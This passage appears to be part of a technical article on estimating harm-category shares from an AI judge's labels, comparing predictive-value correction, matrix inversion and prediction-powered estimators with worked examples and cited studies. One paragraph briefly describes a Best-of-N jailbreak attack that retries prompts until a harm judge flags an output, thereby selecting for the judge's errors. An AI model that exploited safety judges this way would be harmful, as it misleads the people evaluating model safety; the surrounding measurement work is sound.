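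Outputs can therefore be selected by the judge's label when estimating B, although this distorts M. The earlier sample of 100 outputs from each label, which gave a misleading M, would estimate every column of B without bias. Selecting by true category allows a proper estimate of M but distorts B. An evaluator who collected 250 known examples of each category would conclude that 76% of the judge's hate labels are right, when only 53% of them are right in the target set.

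The weights correct for a sample that has too many or too few outputs with a given judge label. Suppose a random sample of 1,000 outputs contains 47 that the judge labelled hate, instead of the expected 37. Experts would then find about 35 hateful outputs instead of 30, and their labels alone would put hate at 3.5%. But the judge has labelled the whole target set, so the evaluator knows that hate labels make up 3.7% of it. Weighting by r brings the estimate back to 3.0%. Weighting can't correct for chance variation among outputs with the same label, such as a sample in which 25 of the 37 hate labels are right instead of 19 or 20.

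### How uncertain is the estimate?

Write B_a for the column of B that belongs to label a, and m_a for the number of validated outputs with that label. For small errors,

t̂ − t ≈ B(r̂ − r) + Σ_a r_a(B̂_a − B_a).

The experts' findings for one label are independent of their findings for another, and also of r̂ once the numbers checked are fixed, so the variances add up to

Cov(t̂) ≈ B[(diag r − rr′)/n]B′ + Σ_a r_a²(diag B_a − B_aB_a′)/m_a.

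As with matrix inversion, the first term is the noise in the judge's shares and the second is the noise in the experts' samples. If the evaluator cares only about these particular target outputs, r is exact and the first term is zero. M⁻¹ usually enlarges both kinds of noise, whereas B averages the noise in r and nothing magnifies the noise in B̂.

When experts validate a random 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs, the predictive-value method estimates the hate share with a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.54 points from the experts' labels alone and 0.97 points from matrix inversion. Without the judge's labels, experts would have to read about 1,470 outputs to get the same precision. About 47% of the remaining variance comes from outputs the judge labelled hate, where its label is right only slightly more than half the time, and another 33% from those it labelled harassment.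 The target set contributes only 5%.

### No negative shares, and no need for matching labels

B̂ and r contain no negative numbers, so neither does their product. The estimate is an average of the columns of B̂, weighted by the judge's shares. Each column is a valid set of shares, so the estimate is too.

A numerical example in Tzavidis and Lin's *Estimating from Cross-sectional Categorical Data Subject to Misclassification and Double Sampling* shows how much this can matter with a poor classifier. The classifier detects only half of the items in a rare category and wrongly puts 23.16% of the other items there. An accurate check of 20,000 items finds 1,000 in the rare category, or 5%. Across all 80,000 items, the classifier puts 23.13% in the category, slightly below the 23.16% expected if the category were empty, so matrix inversion gives an estimate of −0.12%. Of the items that the classifier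 puts in the category, 10.2% belong there, and so do 3.3% of the rest. The predictive-value method therefore gives 0.102 × 0.231 + 0.033 × 0.769, or 4.9%.

Br always gives plausible shares, so an evaluator can't tell from them that the judge's behaviour has changed. With matrix inversion, a large negative share can be a sign of such a change.

The judge's labels also don't have to match the experts' categories. Suppose the judge's answer can't be parsed for 2% of the outputs. Dropping these outputs means assuming that they have the same mix of harms as the rest, which is doubtful if the judge tends to fail on the most graphic ones. The evaluator can instead treat "unparseable" as a fifth label, have experts read a sample of those outputs, and add a fifth column to B. Czaplewski and Catts describe the same situation in satellite mapping, where software may sort pixels into more groups than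 the map has land types. The area of each land type can be estimated without naming the groups, which is only necessary for drawing the map.

The predictive-value method also works when the judge has fewer labels than there are categories, whereas matrix inversion fails. If the judge in the example only labelled outputs harmful or harmless, M would give two equations for four unknown shares. B would have two columns, one for each label. Of the 1,275 outputs labelled harmful, 28.2% are harmless, 35.3% harassment, 22.4% hate and 14.1% violence, and experts would estimate these proportions by reading a sample. With 1,000 validated outputs, the standard error for hate would be 0.49 points, only slightly worse than the 0.44 points with four labels, because most of the benefit comes from separating the many harmless outputs from the rest.

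### Why this is the maximum-likelihood estimate

When the validation set is a random part of the target set, no other shares make the combined data more probable. An output that only the judge has labelled, with label j, contributes a factor r_j to the likelihood. A validated output with label j and true category i contributes r_j B_ij. Multiplying everything together gives

L = Π_j r_j^(n_j) × Π_ij B_ij^(m_ij),

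where n_j counts all target outputs with label j and m_ij counts the validated ones that truly belong to category i. The first product contains only r and the second only B, so each can be maximized separately. The best r_j is the observed share n_j/n, and the best B_ij is the observed proportion of category i among the validated outputs with label j. Since t = Br, the maximum-likelihood estimate of t is the product of the two.

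We can also write the same likelihood in terms of t and M. With four categories, r and B have 3 + 12 free numbers, and so do t and M. Each pair determines the other, so the maximum is the same. Tzavidis and Lin confirmed this in their example by maximizing the likelihood in both forms, which gave 4.91% each time. Tenenbein proved the general result in 1972. Plain matrix inversion gives a different answer because it uses the validation set only to estimate M and doesn't use the experts' direct count of each category.

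The argument requires M to be unrestricted. If an evaluator assumes, for example, that the judge mislabels hate as harassment exactly as often as it mislabels harassment as hate, some combinations of r and B become impossible, and the evaluator can no longer maximize the two products separately. Tang and colleagues had this problem with tables of disease against exposure. The estimates had a simple formula when they put no restrictions on the errors, but the formula no longer gave the maximum when they assumed that errors in the two variables were independent. They recommend finding the maximum numerically in that case.

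### The difference estimator

Researchers who use language models to label text often choose another correction, from prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this framework in 2023 for combining many machine predictions with a few true values. Applied to category shares, it adds the average validation error to the raw shares:

t̂ = r + (1/m) Σ_l (y_l − f_l).

For validated output l, y_l is a vector with a 1 in the experts' category and zeros elsewhere, f_l is the same for the judge's label, and m is the number of validated outputs. The sum equals the experts' shares in the validation set minus the judge's. In the running example, experts label on average 3.0% of outputs as hate and the judge labels 3.7%, so the estimator subtracts 0.7 percentage points from the judge's raw share. The corrections for the four categories sum to zero, so the estimates still sum to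 1, though the estimate for a rare category can be negative. If the target set is much larger than the validation set, the estimator's covariance is close to the covariance of y_l − f_l, divided by m.

In the example, its standard error for hate is 0.53 points, hardly better than the 0.54 points from the experts' labels alone. The estimator counts each additional hate label as a whole additional hateful output, although only about half of the outputs with that label are hateful. A tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's labels by a factor λ, about 0.52 here. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) proves that, in large samples, this tuning is equivalent to fitting a straight line that predicts the truth from the judge's label. With only two labels, a line can reproduce B exactly, so the tuned version and the predictive-value method give nearly the same results. With four labels,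 the line for hate separates hate labels from all others, but it treats outputs labeled harassment, 12% of which are hateful, the same as outputs labeled no-harm, almost none of which are. This loses little precision in the example, where the tuned standard error is 0.45 points.

*Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), which estimates totals from administrative texts that several AI readers have classified, combines the two approaches in one formula. It groups the texts by the pattern of the AI readers' votes, then adds a prediction multiplied by λ within each group. Setting λ to 0 gives post-stratification, and setting it to 1 gives the standard prediction-powered estimator. A prediction can help only by explaining differences within a group. If the texts are grouped by the judge's label, using that label again as the prediction adds nothing, but the judge's confidence score might help.

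### Correcting 17.7 million tweets with 1,000 annotations

*High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (Pournaki and Olbrich, 2026) used the difference estimator with λ fixed at 1. The judge, the open-weight model qwen3:32b, sorted 17.7 million tweets from German trending topics into antagonization (treating an opponent as an enemy or demeaning them), criticism (objecting without doing either) and neither. The two researchers independently labelled the same 1,000 tweets, disagreed on 256, and settled those by discussion.

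Their supplement gives the judge's labels against the human ones, which is enough to calculate B and compare the predictive-value method on the same data:

| Estimate | Antagonization | Criticism | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw shares | 34.2% | 16.8% | 49.0% |
| Human labels alone | 33.0% | 16.9% | 50.1% |
| Difference estimator | 32.7% | 21.1% | 46.2% |
| Predictive-value method | 33.6% | 18.9% | 47.5% |

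The results for antagonization are close together, and all of them support the study's main finding that about a third of the tweets antagonize someone. For criticism, the raw share and the human share are almost equal, but the difference estimator gives a figure more than four points higher. This is because the judge labelled 12.6% of the annotated tweets as criticism but 16.8% of the full corpus, and the difference estimator adds this whole gap to the human share. The predictive-value method adds only about half of it because many of the judge's criticism labels are wrong.

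The gap of 4.2 points is suspiciously large. In a random sample of 1,000 tweets, the judge's criticism share would have a standard error of 1.2 points, so the gap is about 3.5 standard errors. The mix of political camps doesn't explain it, because the gap appears within both the left-leaning and the right-leaning tweets. The judge may have differed slightly between the annotated tweets and the corpus. Pournaki and Olbrich tested candidate models with one program, ollama, and ran the chosen model on the corpus with another, vLLM. If the annotated tweets kept their labels from the first program, small differences in how the two run the model could have changed its error rates. In that case, neither correction would be valid, and the human share of 16.9% would be the safest estimate of criticism. Running the final judge again on the 1,000 annotated tweets would settle the question and take little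 computation.

Pournaki and Olbrich also chose the model, and apparently refined its prompt, using the same 1,000 tweets. *Counting Under Disagreement* stresses that the prediction for a text must not depend on whether the text was drawn for human review. Tuning a judge on the validation set breaks this rule and tends to make its errors rarer there than in the rest of the data. With one prompt and a few dozen candidate models, the effect is probably small, but an evaluator can avoid it by tuning on a separate set.

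Each monthly figure is the judge's raw share minus the same average error. The annotations therefore shift the whole curve without changing its slope, and the reported rise in antagonization from 28% to 37% between two ten-month periods is exactly the rise in the judge's own labels.

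## Which method is more accurate, and when does each fail?

When experts label a random sample of the target set, the predictive-value method is more precise than matrix inversion, often by a factor of two or more. It fails when the validation outputs have a different mix of categories from the target set. Matrix inversion still works when the mix differs, but it is noisy, and it fails when the judge makes different errors on the two sets.

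### Precision with a random sample

Suppose experts label 300 randomly chosen outputs in the running example, and the target set is so large that the judge's shares have almost no sampling noise. The variance formulas for the two methods then give the standard errors below for the 3% hate share. The last column shows how many expert labels would give the same precision without a judge.

| Method | Standard error | Equivalent expert labels |
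|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 0.79 points | 466 |
| Experts' labels alone | 0.98 points | 300 |
| Matrix inversion | 1.66 points | 106 |

An evaluator who chooses inversion here pays for 300 expert labels and gets the precision of 106.

This ranking of the two corrections holds beyond the example. For two categories, Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples inversion has a higher variance than even the untuned difference estimator, unless the judge is perfect. Meertens and colleagues cite a proof by Kloos and others that the predictive-value method always has the lower mean squared error for two categories and a random sample. With more categories, the predictive-value estimate is still the maximum-likelihood estimate, so inversion can't be more accurate in large samples.

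Whether inversion at least beats the experts' labels alone depends on the judge and on how rare the category is. For two categories and a judge that is right with probability q in both, the condition that Lee and colleagues derive simplifies to

q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)² ≤ t(1 − t).

The judge must be about 85% accurate when half the outputs are harmful, and more than 97% accurate when 3% are. Most categories in a harm taxonomy occur in 3% of outputs or less, so few judges will be accurate enough.

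The same problem occurs with real data. Chen and colleagues estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models on Chatbot Arena, using human votes on a tenth of the comparisons, which was fewer than 50 votes per pair of models. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% confidence intervals from inversion had average widths of 0.76 to 0.96. A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so these intervals are almost uninformative. The intervals from their efficient estimator, which for two labels is the predictive-value method, were 0.27 to 0.30 wide and contained the true rate about as often as they should.

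The noise can also make a correct ranking wrong. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by their win rates, using human votes on 10% of the comparisons for calibration. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw verdicts gave exactly the right order in 86 of 100 random splits, but correction by inversion reduced that to 46. When 40% of the comparisons were used for calibration, the correction raised the figure from 61 to 75. It also helped with two judges whose raw rankings were nearly always wrong, increasing the number of correct rankings from 0 to 37 for Gemini 3 Flash.

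### Why inversion can be worse than ignoring the judge

Write e for the experts' shares in the validation set and s for the judge's shares in the same set. Both estimated matrices come from the same table of validated outputs, so M̂e = s and B̂s = e exactly. Each estimator can therefore be written as the experts' shares plus an adjustment for the gap between the judge's shares in the two sets:

t̂ = e + Λ(r − s).

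The estimators differ only in the matrix Λ. It is zero when only the experts' labels are used, B̂ for the predictive-value method, the identity matrix for the difference estimator, and M̂⁻¹ for inversion. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the two-category version of inversion, which divides the gap by sensitivity + specificity − 1.

In a random sample, the gap r − s is due to chance. Suppose the 300 validated outputs include 14 labeled hate instead of the expected 11, and three fewer labeled no harm. Hate labels are right 53% of the time, so experts will find on average 1.6 more hateful outputs than in a typical sample, and their estimate will be half a percentage point too high. The predictive-value method subtracts 1.6 outputs, which removes this error. The difference estimator subtracts 3 and ends up about half a point too low. Inversion subtracts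 5.1 and ends up 1.2 points too low, more than twice the error in the experts' estimate.

The large adjustment would make sense if the target set truly had fewer hateful outputs than the validation set. Each missing hateful output would remove only 0.65 hate labels on average, so the estimate should fall by more than the number of missing labels. Inversion makes the same adjustment for every gap, including gaps caused by random sampling.

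### Two ways to fit one table

Both methods can be seen as rescaling the validation table so that its judge-label totals match the judge's shares in the target set. The predictive-value method multiplies the table's entries by one factor for each judge label, while inversion uses one factor for each true category. Inversion gives a negative share when no set of positive factors makes the totals match.

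The two methods therefore coincide if the evaluator reweights the table by judge label before estimating M. Write P*_ij = B̂_ij r_j for the reweighted table, with true categories in rows and judge labels in columns. Its row totals are t* = B̂r, the predictive-value estimate, and its column totals are r. Dividing each row by its total gives a new misclassification matrix M*, with M*_ji = P*_ij / t*_i. Adding up over the true categories gives M*t* = r, so if M* has an inverse,

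M*⁻¹r = t* = B̂r.

Suppose experts label 200 validated outputs as either harmful or harmless. They find 20 harmful and 180 harmless, and the judge flags 16 of the harmful outputs and 18 of the harmless ones. The judge therefore flags 17% of the validated outputs, but it flags 20% of the target set. Plain inversion uses a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 and estimates a harm rate of 14.3%, while the predictive-value method estimates 11.3%. Reweighting the validated outputs to match the target set, with 40 flagged and 160 not flagged, changes the sensitivity to 0.8300 and the specificity to 0.8806. Inversion with these rates gives (0.20 + 0.8806 − 1) / 0.7106, which is also 11.3%.

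Reweighting fixes inversion's poor precision, but the result then depends on the validation set having the same category mix as the target set. If an evaluator borrows a validation set from another model and weights it at all, the weights should therefore match the judge's shares for that other model. Weighting it to the judge's shares for the new target would turn inversion into the predictive-value method without any warning.

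### A test with 21 kinds of land cover

Czaplewski and Catts compared the methods on a much larger table. They started from 282 field plots in North Carolina, which the US Forest Service had classified on the ground and interpreters had classified from aerial photographs. The 21 categories included pasture, urban land and several types of forest at different stages of growth. Many possible errors never occurred in the sample, so they smoothed the table to give every error some probability and then treated the smoothed table as the truth. They merged categories to make eight classification systems, ranging from 4 to 21 categories. The interpreters were right on 94.6% of plots in the easiest system and 55.9% in the most detailed one.

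For each system, they simulated validation samples of between 50 and 2,000 plots, drawing 20,000 to 80,000 samples per setting, and applied both corrections to each. Inversion often gave negative shares or had no solution:

| Categories | Plots classified correctly | Plots in the sample | Infeasible estimates from inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75–95% | 50–100 | 25–40% |
| 10 | 62–73% | 500 | 30–80% |
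| 21 | 56% | up to 2,000 | 100% |

The predictive-value method produced almost no infeasible estimates in the first two rows, and none in the third once the sample reached 1,000 plots. It fails only when a label never occurs in the sample, which leaves a column of B empty.

Both corrections were much less biased than the raw shares. The predictive-value method was virtually unbiased in every setting. Inversion needed 200 to 600 plots to lose its bias with four categories, and it was still biased with 2,000 plots in the systems with 10 and 14 categories. Part of this bias may arise because the study averaged only the feasible estimates, and discarding samples that give a rare category a negative share raises that category's average. An evaluator who redraws or discards a validation set after seeing a negative share would introduce the same bias.

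The difference in precision was just as large. In one system with four categories and another with ten, inversion needed 2,000 plots to match the predictive-value method's precision with 200 to 400. The two methods were about equally precise only in the easiest system. Czaplewski and Catts warn that inversion might do better with other error tables. The maximum-likelihood argument makes that unlikely for large random samples, but it doesn't cover small ones.

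Czaplewski and Catts recommend 500 to 1,000 randomly chosen plots because larger samples bring diminishing returns. The relative standard error of each category fell roughly with the square root of the sample size. By their fitted curve, going from 100 to 200 plots reduces it by about 31%, and going from 1,000 to 1,100 reduces it by only 5%. A sample of the recommended size may still be too small for a given purpose. In the running example, the standard error of the hate share would be 20% of the true share with 500 labels and 14% with 1,000, so a developer who wants to detect a 10% reduction in hate would need far more labels. They also want a separate sample of this size for every region or photo interpreter with different error rates. For AI judges, that could mean a separate sample for every model under evaluation.

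Walsh and Burk (1993), in *Calibration of satellite classifications of land area*, found that the predictive-value method consistently did better across a broad range of land-type mixes, classifier accuracies and sample sizes. They add that the usual variance estimates for both methods are valid only for a simple random sample. An evaluator who samples by judge label needs the stratified formula instead.

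The epidemiological evidence is less one-sided. Morrissey and Spiegelman compared the two methods for estimating odds ratios, which measure how strongly an exposure is associated with a disease. If records of exposure have different error rates for sick and healthy people, the predictive-value method is always more efficient. In a study of sudden infant death syndrome, its efficiency relative to maximum likelihood was 0.99, compared with 0.19 for inversion, so inversion would need about five times as much data. But if the error rates are the same in both groups, neither method is always better. Inversion can then pool the validation data from both groups to estimate their shared M. The predictive-value method can't, because B differs between groups with different exposure rates even when M is the same. Evaluators face the same choice between methods when they use one judge to compare two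 AI models.

### When the mix of categories changes

Suppose an evaluator has validated the judge on the running example's model and now wants to assess a second model, which produces much more hate. Its true shares are 80% no harm, 5% harassment, 12% hate and 3% violence. If M is the same, the judge's expected shares are Mt, and the evaluator can apply either the old B or M⁻¹ to them:

| | No harm | Harassment | Hate | Violence |
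|---|---|---|---|---|
| True shares | 80.0% | 5.0% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Raw shares | 78.2% | 8.4% | 9.5% | 3.9% |
| Predictive values, old B | 83.4% | 7.4% | 6.4% | 2.8% |
| Inversion, true M | 80.0% | 5.0% | 12.0% | 3.0% |

Using the first model's B to correct the second model's hate estimate makes it worse than no correction. The share of the judge's hate labels that are right rises from 53% for the first model to 82% for the second, because there is more hate to find and less harmless text to mislabel. The old B still discounts the labels at the first model's rate, so the estimated hate rate rises from 3% to only 6.4%, while the true rate rises to 12%.

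The formula t̂ = e + Λ(r − s) also explains this result. The gap between the judge's shares, r − s, now mostly reflects a real change, and equals M times the change in the true shares. Only Λ = M⁻¹ recovers the full change. The difference estimator falls in between, with an estimate of 8.8% hate.

Meertens and colleagues worked out the size of this bias for two categories. The predictive-value method misses a fixed fraction of any change in the true share, and a larger validation set doesn't reduce that fraction. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both at most 90%, the method misses at least 36% of the change. The fraction is larger for rare categories. By their formula, it is 67% for a judge that is right 95% of the time and a category that made up 3% of the validation set. They conclude that official statisticians shouldn't apply the method to a time series unless they collect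 new labelled data in every period. A developer who tracks harm rates from month to month with one old validation set would likewise underestimate both improvements and deterioration.

Lee and colleagues tested five estimators under a change of this kind. They reused their simulated judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. The target set had 1,000 items with a true accuracy of 50%, while the accuracy in the validation set, which had 200 items, varied from 25% to 75%. They repeated each setting 10,000 times and found that only inversion stayed unbiased throughout. Their settings imply these average estimates in large samples:

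| Estimator | Validation accuracy 25% | Validation accuracy 50% | Validation accuracy 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Experts' labels alone | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Difference estimator | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Predictive values | 32% | 50% | 66% |
| Matrix inversion | 50% | 50% | 50% |

They argue for inversion because evaluators often work under these conditions. Human labels are expensive, so evaluators collect them once, sometimes choosing examples that reveal the judge's errors. They then apply those labels to batches of outputs whose accuracy varies, while the judge and its prompt stay the same.

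But inversion can be inaccurate even though it is unbiased. In the second model's example, an evaluator would have to estimate M from the first model's outputs, and a random sample of 300 contains only about nine hateful ones. The estimate of the second model's hate share would then have a standard error of about 4 points. That is still better than the predictive-value method, whose bias alone is 5.6 points, but it is a large error for a 12% share. Meertens and colleagues found settings in which the predictive-value method had the lower mean squared error however much the mix changed. These settings combined a rare category, 50 validated items and a classifier that was right only 60 to 70% of the time.

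Evaluators can check for a changed mix without new expert labels by comparing the judge's shares in the validation and target sets. Here the judge's hate share rises from 3.7% to 9.5%, a rise of more than five standard errors for a sample of 300. If the shares are close, both methods give nearly the same answer. If they aren't, either the mix or M has changed, but evaluators can't tell which from the judge's shares alone, because the four shares provide only three independent numbers and the four-category M has 12 error rates that could have changed.

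### Does M stay the same?

As the earlier example of coded hate showed, M can change when the outputs within a category become harder to recognize. Suppose the judge recognizes only 50% of the second model's hate instead of 65%, and calls 40% of it harassment instead of 25%. Inversion with the old M then has an error of

M_old⁻¹(M_new − M_old)t,

where t is the second model's true shares. It gives 8.3% hate instead of 12%, and 8.9% harassment instead of 5%. The raw hate share would be 7.7%, so the correction removes little of the error. An evaluator would also wrongly conclude that the second model produces more harassment than hate.

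Fiedler looked for such differences between two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Both answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and the judges saw only the reasoning and had to decide whether that reasoning led to the right answer. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The table shows what happens when an evaluator estimates the judge's error rates on Qwen and applies them to both models.

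| Estimate | Gemma's accuracy | Qwen's accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Raw judge | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Inversion, Qwen's error rates for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |
| Inversion, separate error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 |
| Tuned difference estimator, separate labels | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 |

Correcting with the borrowed error rates puts Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19, when it was actually ahead. With separate error rates, the interval no longer rules out a Gemma lead, but it runs from −64 to +53 because the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The tuned difference estimator correctly puts Gemma ahead but gets the size of the lead wrong. All these estimates come from a single random split of the questions, so an unrepresentative set of calibration questions may explain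 some of the remaining errors.

Mathematics was a milder case but in one way more worrying, because the judge's quality, measured as sensitivity + specificity − 1, did not differ significantly between the models. Their accuracy differed by no more than 0.3 points, yet inversion with Qwen's error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's quality for each model and the difference between them with a confidence interval, but considers an interval that includes zero necessary but not sufficient for sharing a calibration between models. For a harm taxonomy, a single quality score would be even less informative, because it doesn't show which wrong labels the judge assigns.

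Safety evaluations also change the outputs that a judge sees. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four harm judges with 6,642 human labels on the outputs of four models under different jailbreak attacks. The judges' accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the type of harm, and averaged only slightly better than chance on data balanced between harmful and harmless outputs. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, tries many variations of a prompt and keeps an output that a judge considers harmful. With up to 10,000 attempts, even a low false-alarm rate will eventually produce a false alarm, so the attack selects for the judge's mistakes. An M estimated from ordinary outputs would badly understate the rate of false alarms among the selected ones.

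The near-chance result probably doesn't reflect how these judges perform on everyday outputs. The annotators read only responses that another judge had already flagged, so the harmless ones are unusually hard to recognize as harmless. Because of this selection, the labels also aren't enough to estimate a full M. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects the attack success rates by multiplying them by the proportion of flags that are correct. This is half of the predictive-value method, and it leaves out harmful outputs that the judge missed.

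Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied a related question for judges that report a probability of correctness instead of a category. They transferred calibrations between eight domains, including mathematics, summarization and code, 1,176 times. A calibration borrowed from another domain did harm at a rate of 0.34, compared with 0.09 for one that used 16 labels from the target domain. Most of the 13 judges were small open models, so the rates may be different for stronger ones. But Afrin and Shihab also prove that, without assumptions about how the domains differ, no method can guarantee a good calibration from labelled data in one domain and unlabelled data in another, so more judge verdicts can't replace expert labels from the target domain.

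An evaluator who borrows the first model's M to save labels will save few if they first check that it applies to the second model. Detecting a drop from 65% to 50% in the share of hateful outputs the judge recognizes, at two standard errors, takes about 85 hateful outputs from each model. To find that many, experts would have to read about 700 random outputs from the second model. With those 700 labels, the predictive-value method would estimate the second model's 12% hate share directly, with a standard error of 0.8 points, without the first model's M. Borrowing makes more sense across a long series of similar models, if checks on several of them have found the same error rates.

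### Which method fits which validation set?

| Validation set | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the target set | Predictive values | Too few examples of rare harms |
| Target outputs sampled by judge label | Predictive values | Errors concentrated in the large no-harm group |
| Examples collected by true category | Matrix inversion | Examples easier or harder than those in the target set |
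| Outputs of another model | Matrix inversion | Different judge errors on the new model |

In the first two cases, the experts read outputs from the target set itself, so B reflects both the right mix and the judge's behavior on this particular model. The evaluator doesn't have to assume that M is the same anywhere else.

Examples collected by true category often come from old incident reports or red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. These sources can supply many examples of rare harms, but in arbitrary proportions, so a B estimated from them is meaningless. Czaplewski and Catts accept hand-picked reference plots if the plots give nearly unbiased error rates, but add that this is difficult to verify. Blatant examples are the easiest to collect, and a judge that classifies those well will seem more reliable than it is.

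When the labeled outputs come from another model, inversion is a reasonable first estimate, especially if the shares the judge assigns to each category have clearly changed. But labeling even a few of the new model's outputs allows a more accurate estimate. If experts labeled a random 100 outputs from the second model in the example, the standard error for hate would be about 2.1 points with the predictive-value method and 3.2 with the labels alone. With inversion, using the M estimated from 300 of the first model's outputs, it is 4 points even if the judge's errors haven't changed.

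## What do sparse and empty validation cells do to the estimates?

A random validation sample contains few examples of rare harms. If experts label 300 random outputs from the running example, they will find about 270 harmless ones, 15 of harassment, 9 of hate and 6 of violence. The judge's labels divide these small groups further. On average, the 16 cells of the validation table contain:

| Judge's label | True N | True A | True H | True V | Total |
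|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 259.2 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 261.75 |
| A | 5.4 | 10.5 | 2.25 | 0.6 | 18.75 |
| H | 2.7 | 2.25 | 5.85 | 0.3 | 11.1 |
| V | 2.7 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 8.4 |

Six of the 12 error cells hold fewer than one output on average, and a typical sample leaves about four of them empty. The smallest cell, violent outputs that the judge labels as hate, makes up 0.1% of the target set. Experts would have to label 1,000 random outputs to expect one such case, and about 3,000 to be 95% sure of seeing at least one.

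The row totals are small too. Westfall (2011), writing about forest inventories, notes that post-stratification gives no control over how many cases fall into each group, and cites a recommendation of at least 20 per group. In the example, all three harm labels have row totals below 20. Experts would need to label more than 700 random outputs to expect 20 with the violence label.

### Thin cells in published validation tables

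Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tested systems that answer questions from retrieved documents after an attacker had planted a false document. A GPT-5-mini judge sorted the answers into seven categories, and Korn compared its labels with human ones on 384 answers. The precision and recall that Korn reports imply these counts:

| Category | Human count | Judge's count | Both agree |
|---|---|---|---|
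| Confident and correct | 210 | 199 | 189 |
| Correct, points out the contradiction | 16 | 33 | 16 |
| Uncertain but correct | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Hedging between answers | 56 | 63 | 47 |
| Uncertain and incorrect | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Confident and incorrect | 57 | 61 | 55 |
| No answer | 29 | 21 | 21 |

The judge agreed with the human labels on 86.5% of the 384 answers, leaving 52 disagreements from which to estimate 42 error rates. It correctly labeled two of the three "uncertain and incorrect" answers, which gives a 95% interval of 21% to 94% for that rate. For the 13 "uncertain but correct" answers, the interval is 4% to 42%. Korn merges both categories into larger ones for the main results, which avoids estimating rates from so few cases but loses some detail. Even so, Korn considers the 384 answers too few to check the judge separately on each of the four systems.

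Splitting the validation data by system quickly leaves many cells empty. Pramanik, Zeger and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Structure and Country-specific Heterogeneity in Misclassification Matrices*, met this problem when studying software that infers a cause of death from interviews with the family. They had 570 newborn deaths from six countries, each with a reliable diagnosis from tissue samples and sorted into one of five causes. A separate five-by-five matrix for each country gave 150 cells in total. About a third of those cells were empty, and three quarters held six deaths or fewer. Pooling the countries would fill the cells, but the error rates differed so much between countries that a pooled matrix would bias the results.

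Sometimes a category has almost no validation data. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three language models sort 6,639 security and harm incidents into 20 risk categories. For one category, they had only one check of whether the models' label was right, and they estimated the precision of the models' labels there at 33%, with a 90% interval from 3% to 78%. For 16 of the 20 categories, they had no measurement of what share of the AI-harm incidents the models found. They assumed about 1%, so each incident found stands for roughly a hundred, and the corrected count depends far more on the assumption than on the data.

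### What a thin column does to matrix inversion

With 300 random outputs, the hate column of M is estimated from about nine examples. Suppose the judge labelled six of them hate, two harassment and one no harm, which is close to the average, and all the other columns are exactly right. Inversion then gives 2.9% hate and 5.1% harassment, close to the true shares of 3% and 5%. If the judge had instead labelled two of those six hateful outputs as harassment, inversion would give 5.1% hate and 2.8% harassment. Changing two labels nearly reverses the two shares, and the harassment estimate is wrong even though the harassment column is exactly right.

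If the sample contains no examples of a category, its column is undefined and M has no inverse. The violence column is undefined in only 0.2% of samples of 300 random outputs, but in 13% of samples of 100. A category that makes up 0.1% of outputs is missing from 37% of samples even when 1,000 outputs are labeled. Deleting the missing category from M is a poor solution because it amounts to assuming that the target set doesn't contain the category either. Inversion then assigns the judge's labels for that harm to other categories.

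An empty cell distorts the estimates most when it is in the no-harm column, because that column applies to 90% of the outputs. The judge labels 1% of harmless outputs as hate, so the 270 harmless outputs in the sample should include two or three such errors. About 7% of samples contain none. Inverting the matrix then counts all the hate labels on harmless outputs as evidence of real harm, and the estimated hate rate rises from 3% to about 4.5%.

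### Harm hidden under the no-harm label

Thin cells affect the predictive-value method differently. Each column of B is estimated from the outputs with one judge label. A random sample always contains plenty of outputs labelled no harm, but harm is rare among them. Of the 8,725 outputs with that label, 15 (0.17%) are hateful.

If experts check 200 of those outputs, they will find no hate in 71% of samples. The no-harm label will then add nothing to the estimated hate share, although its true contribution is 0.15 percentage points. In another 24% of samples, experts will find exactly one hateful output. That output is 0.5% of the 200, and the label covers 87.25% of the target set, so it adds 0.44 points. With 200 checks, the estimated contribution can't fall between zero and 0.44 points. The estimates are right on average, but most are slightly too low and a few are much too high.

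Geographers have the same problem when they measure deforestation. A satellite map might show a huge area of intact forest and a small area of clearing. If a sampled point in the "intact" area turns out to be cleared, it represents a very large piece of land. Olofsson, Arévalo and colleagues (2020) warn in *Mitigating the effects of omission errors on area and area change estimates* that such errors can make the estimate too uncertain to prove that deforestation has fallen, and countries that are paid for reducing deforestation can then lose the payment. An AI developer trying to show that a new model produces less hate could fail for the same reason.

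### Why zero cases doesn't mean zero risk

The usual error formulas give an empty cell zero variance. In the predictive-value method, the no-harm label contributes r_N² × B_HN(1 − B_HN)/m_N to the variance of the hate share, where B_HN is the proportion of hate among outputs with that label and m_N is the number checked. If experts find no hate among the checked outputs, the estimated B_HN is zero, and so is this term. The bootstrap, which resamples the data to see how much the estimate varies, has the same problem, because if 200 outputs include no hate, every sample drawn from them will also include none.

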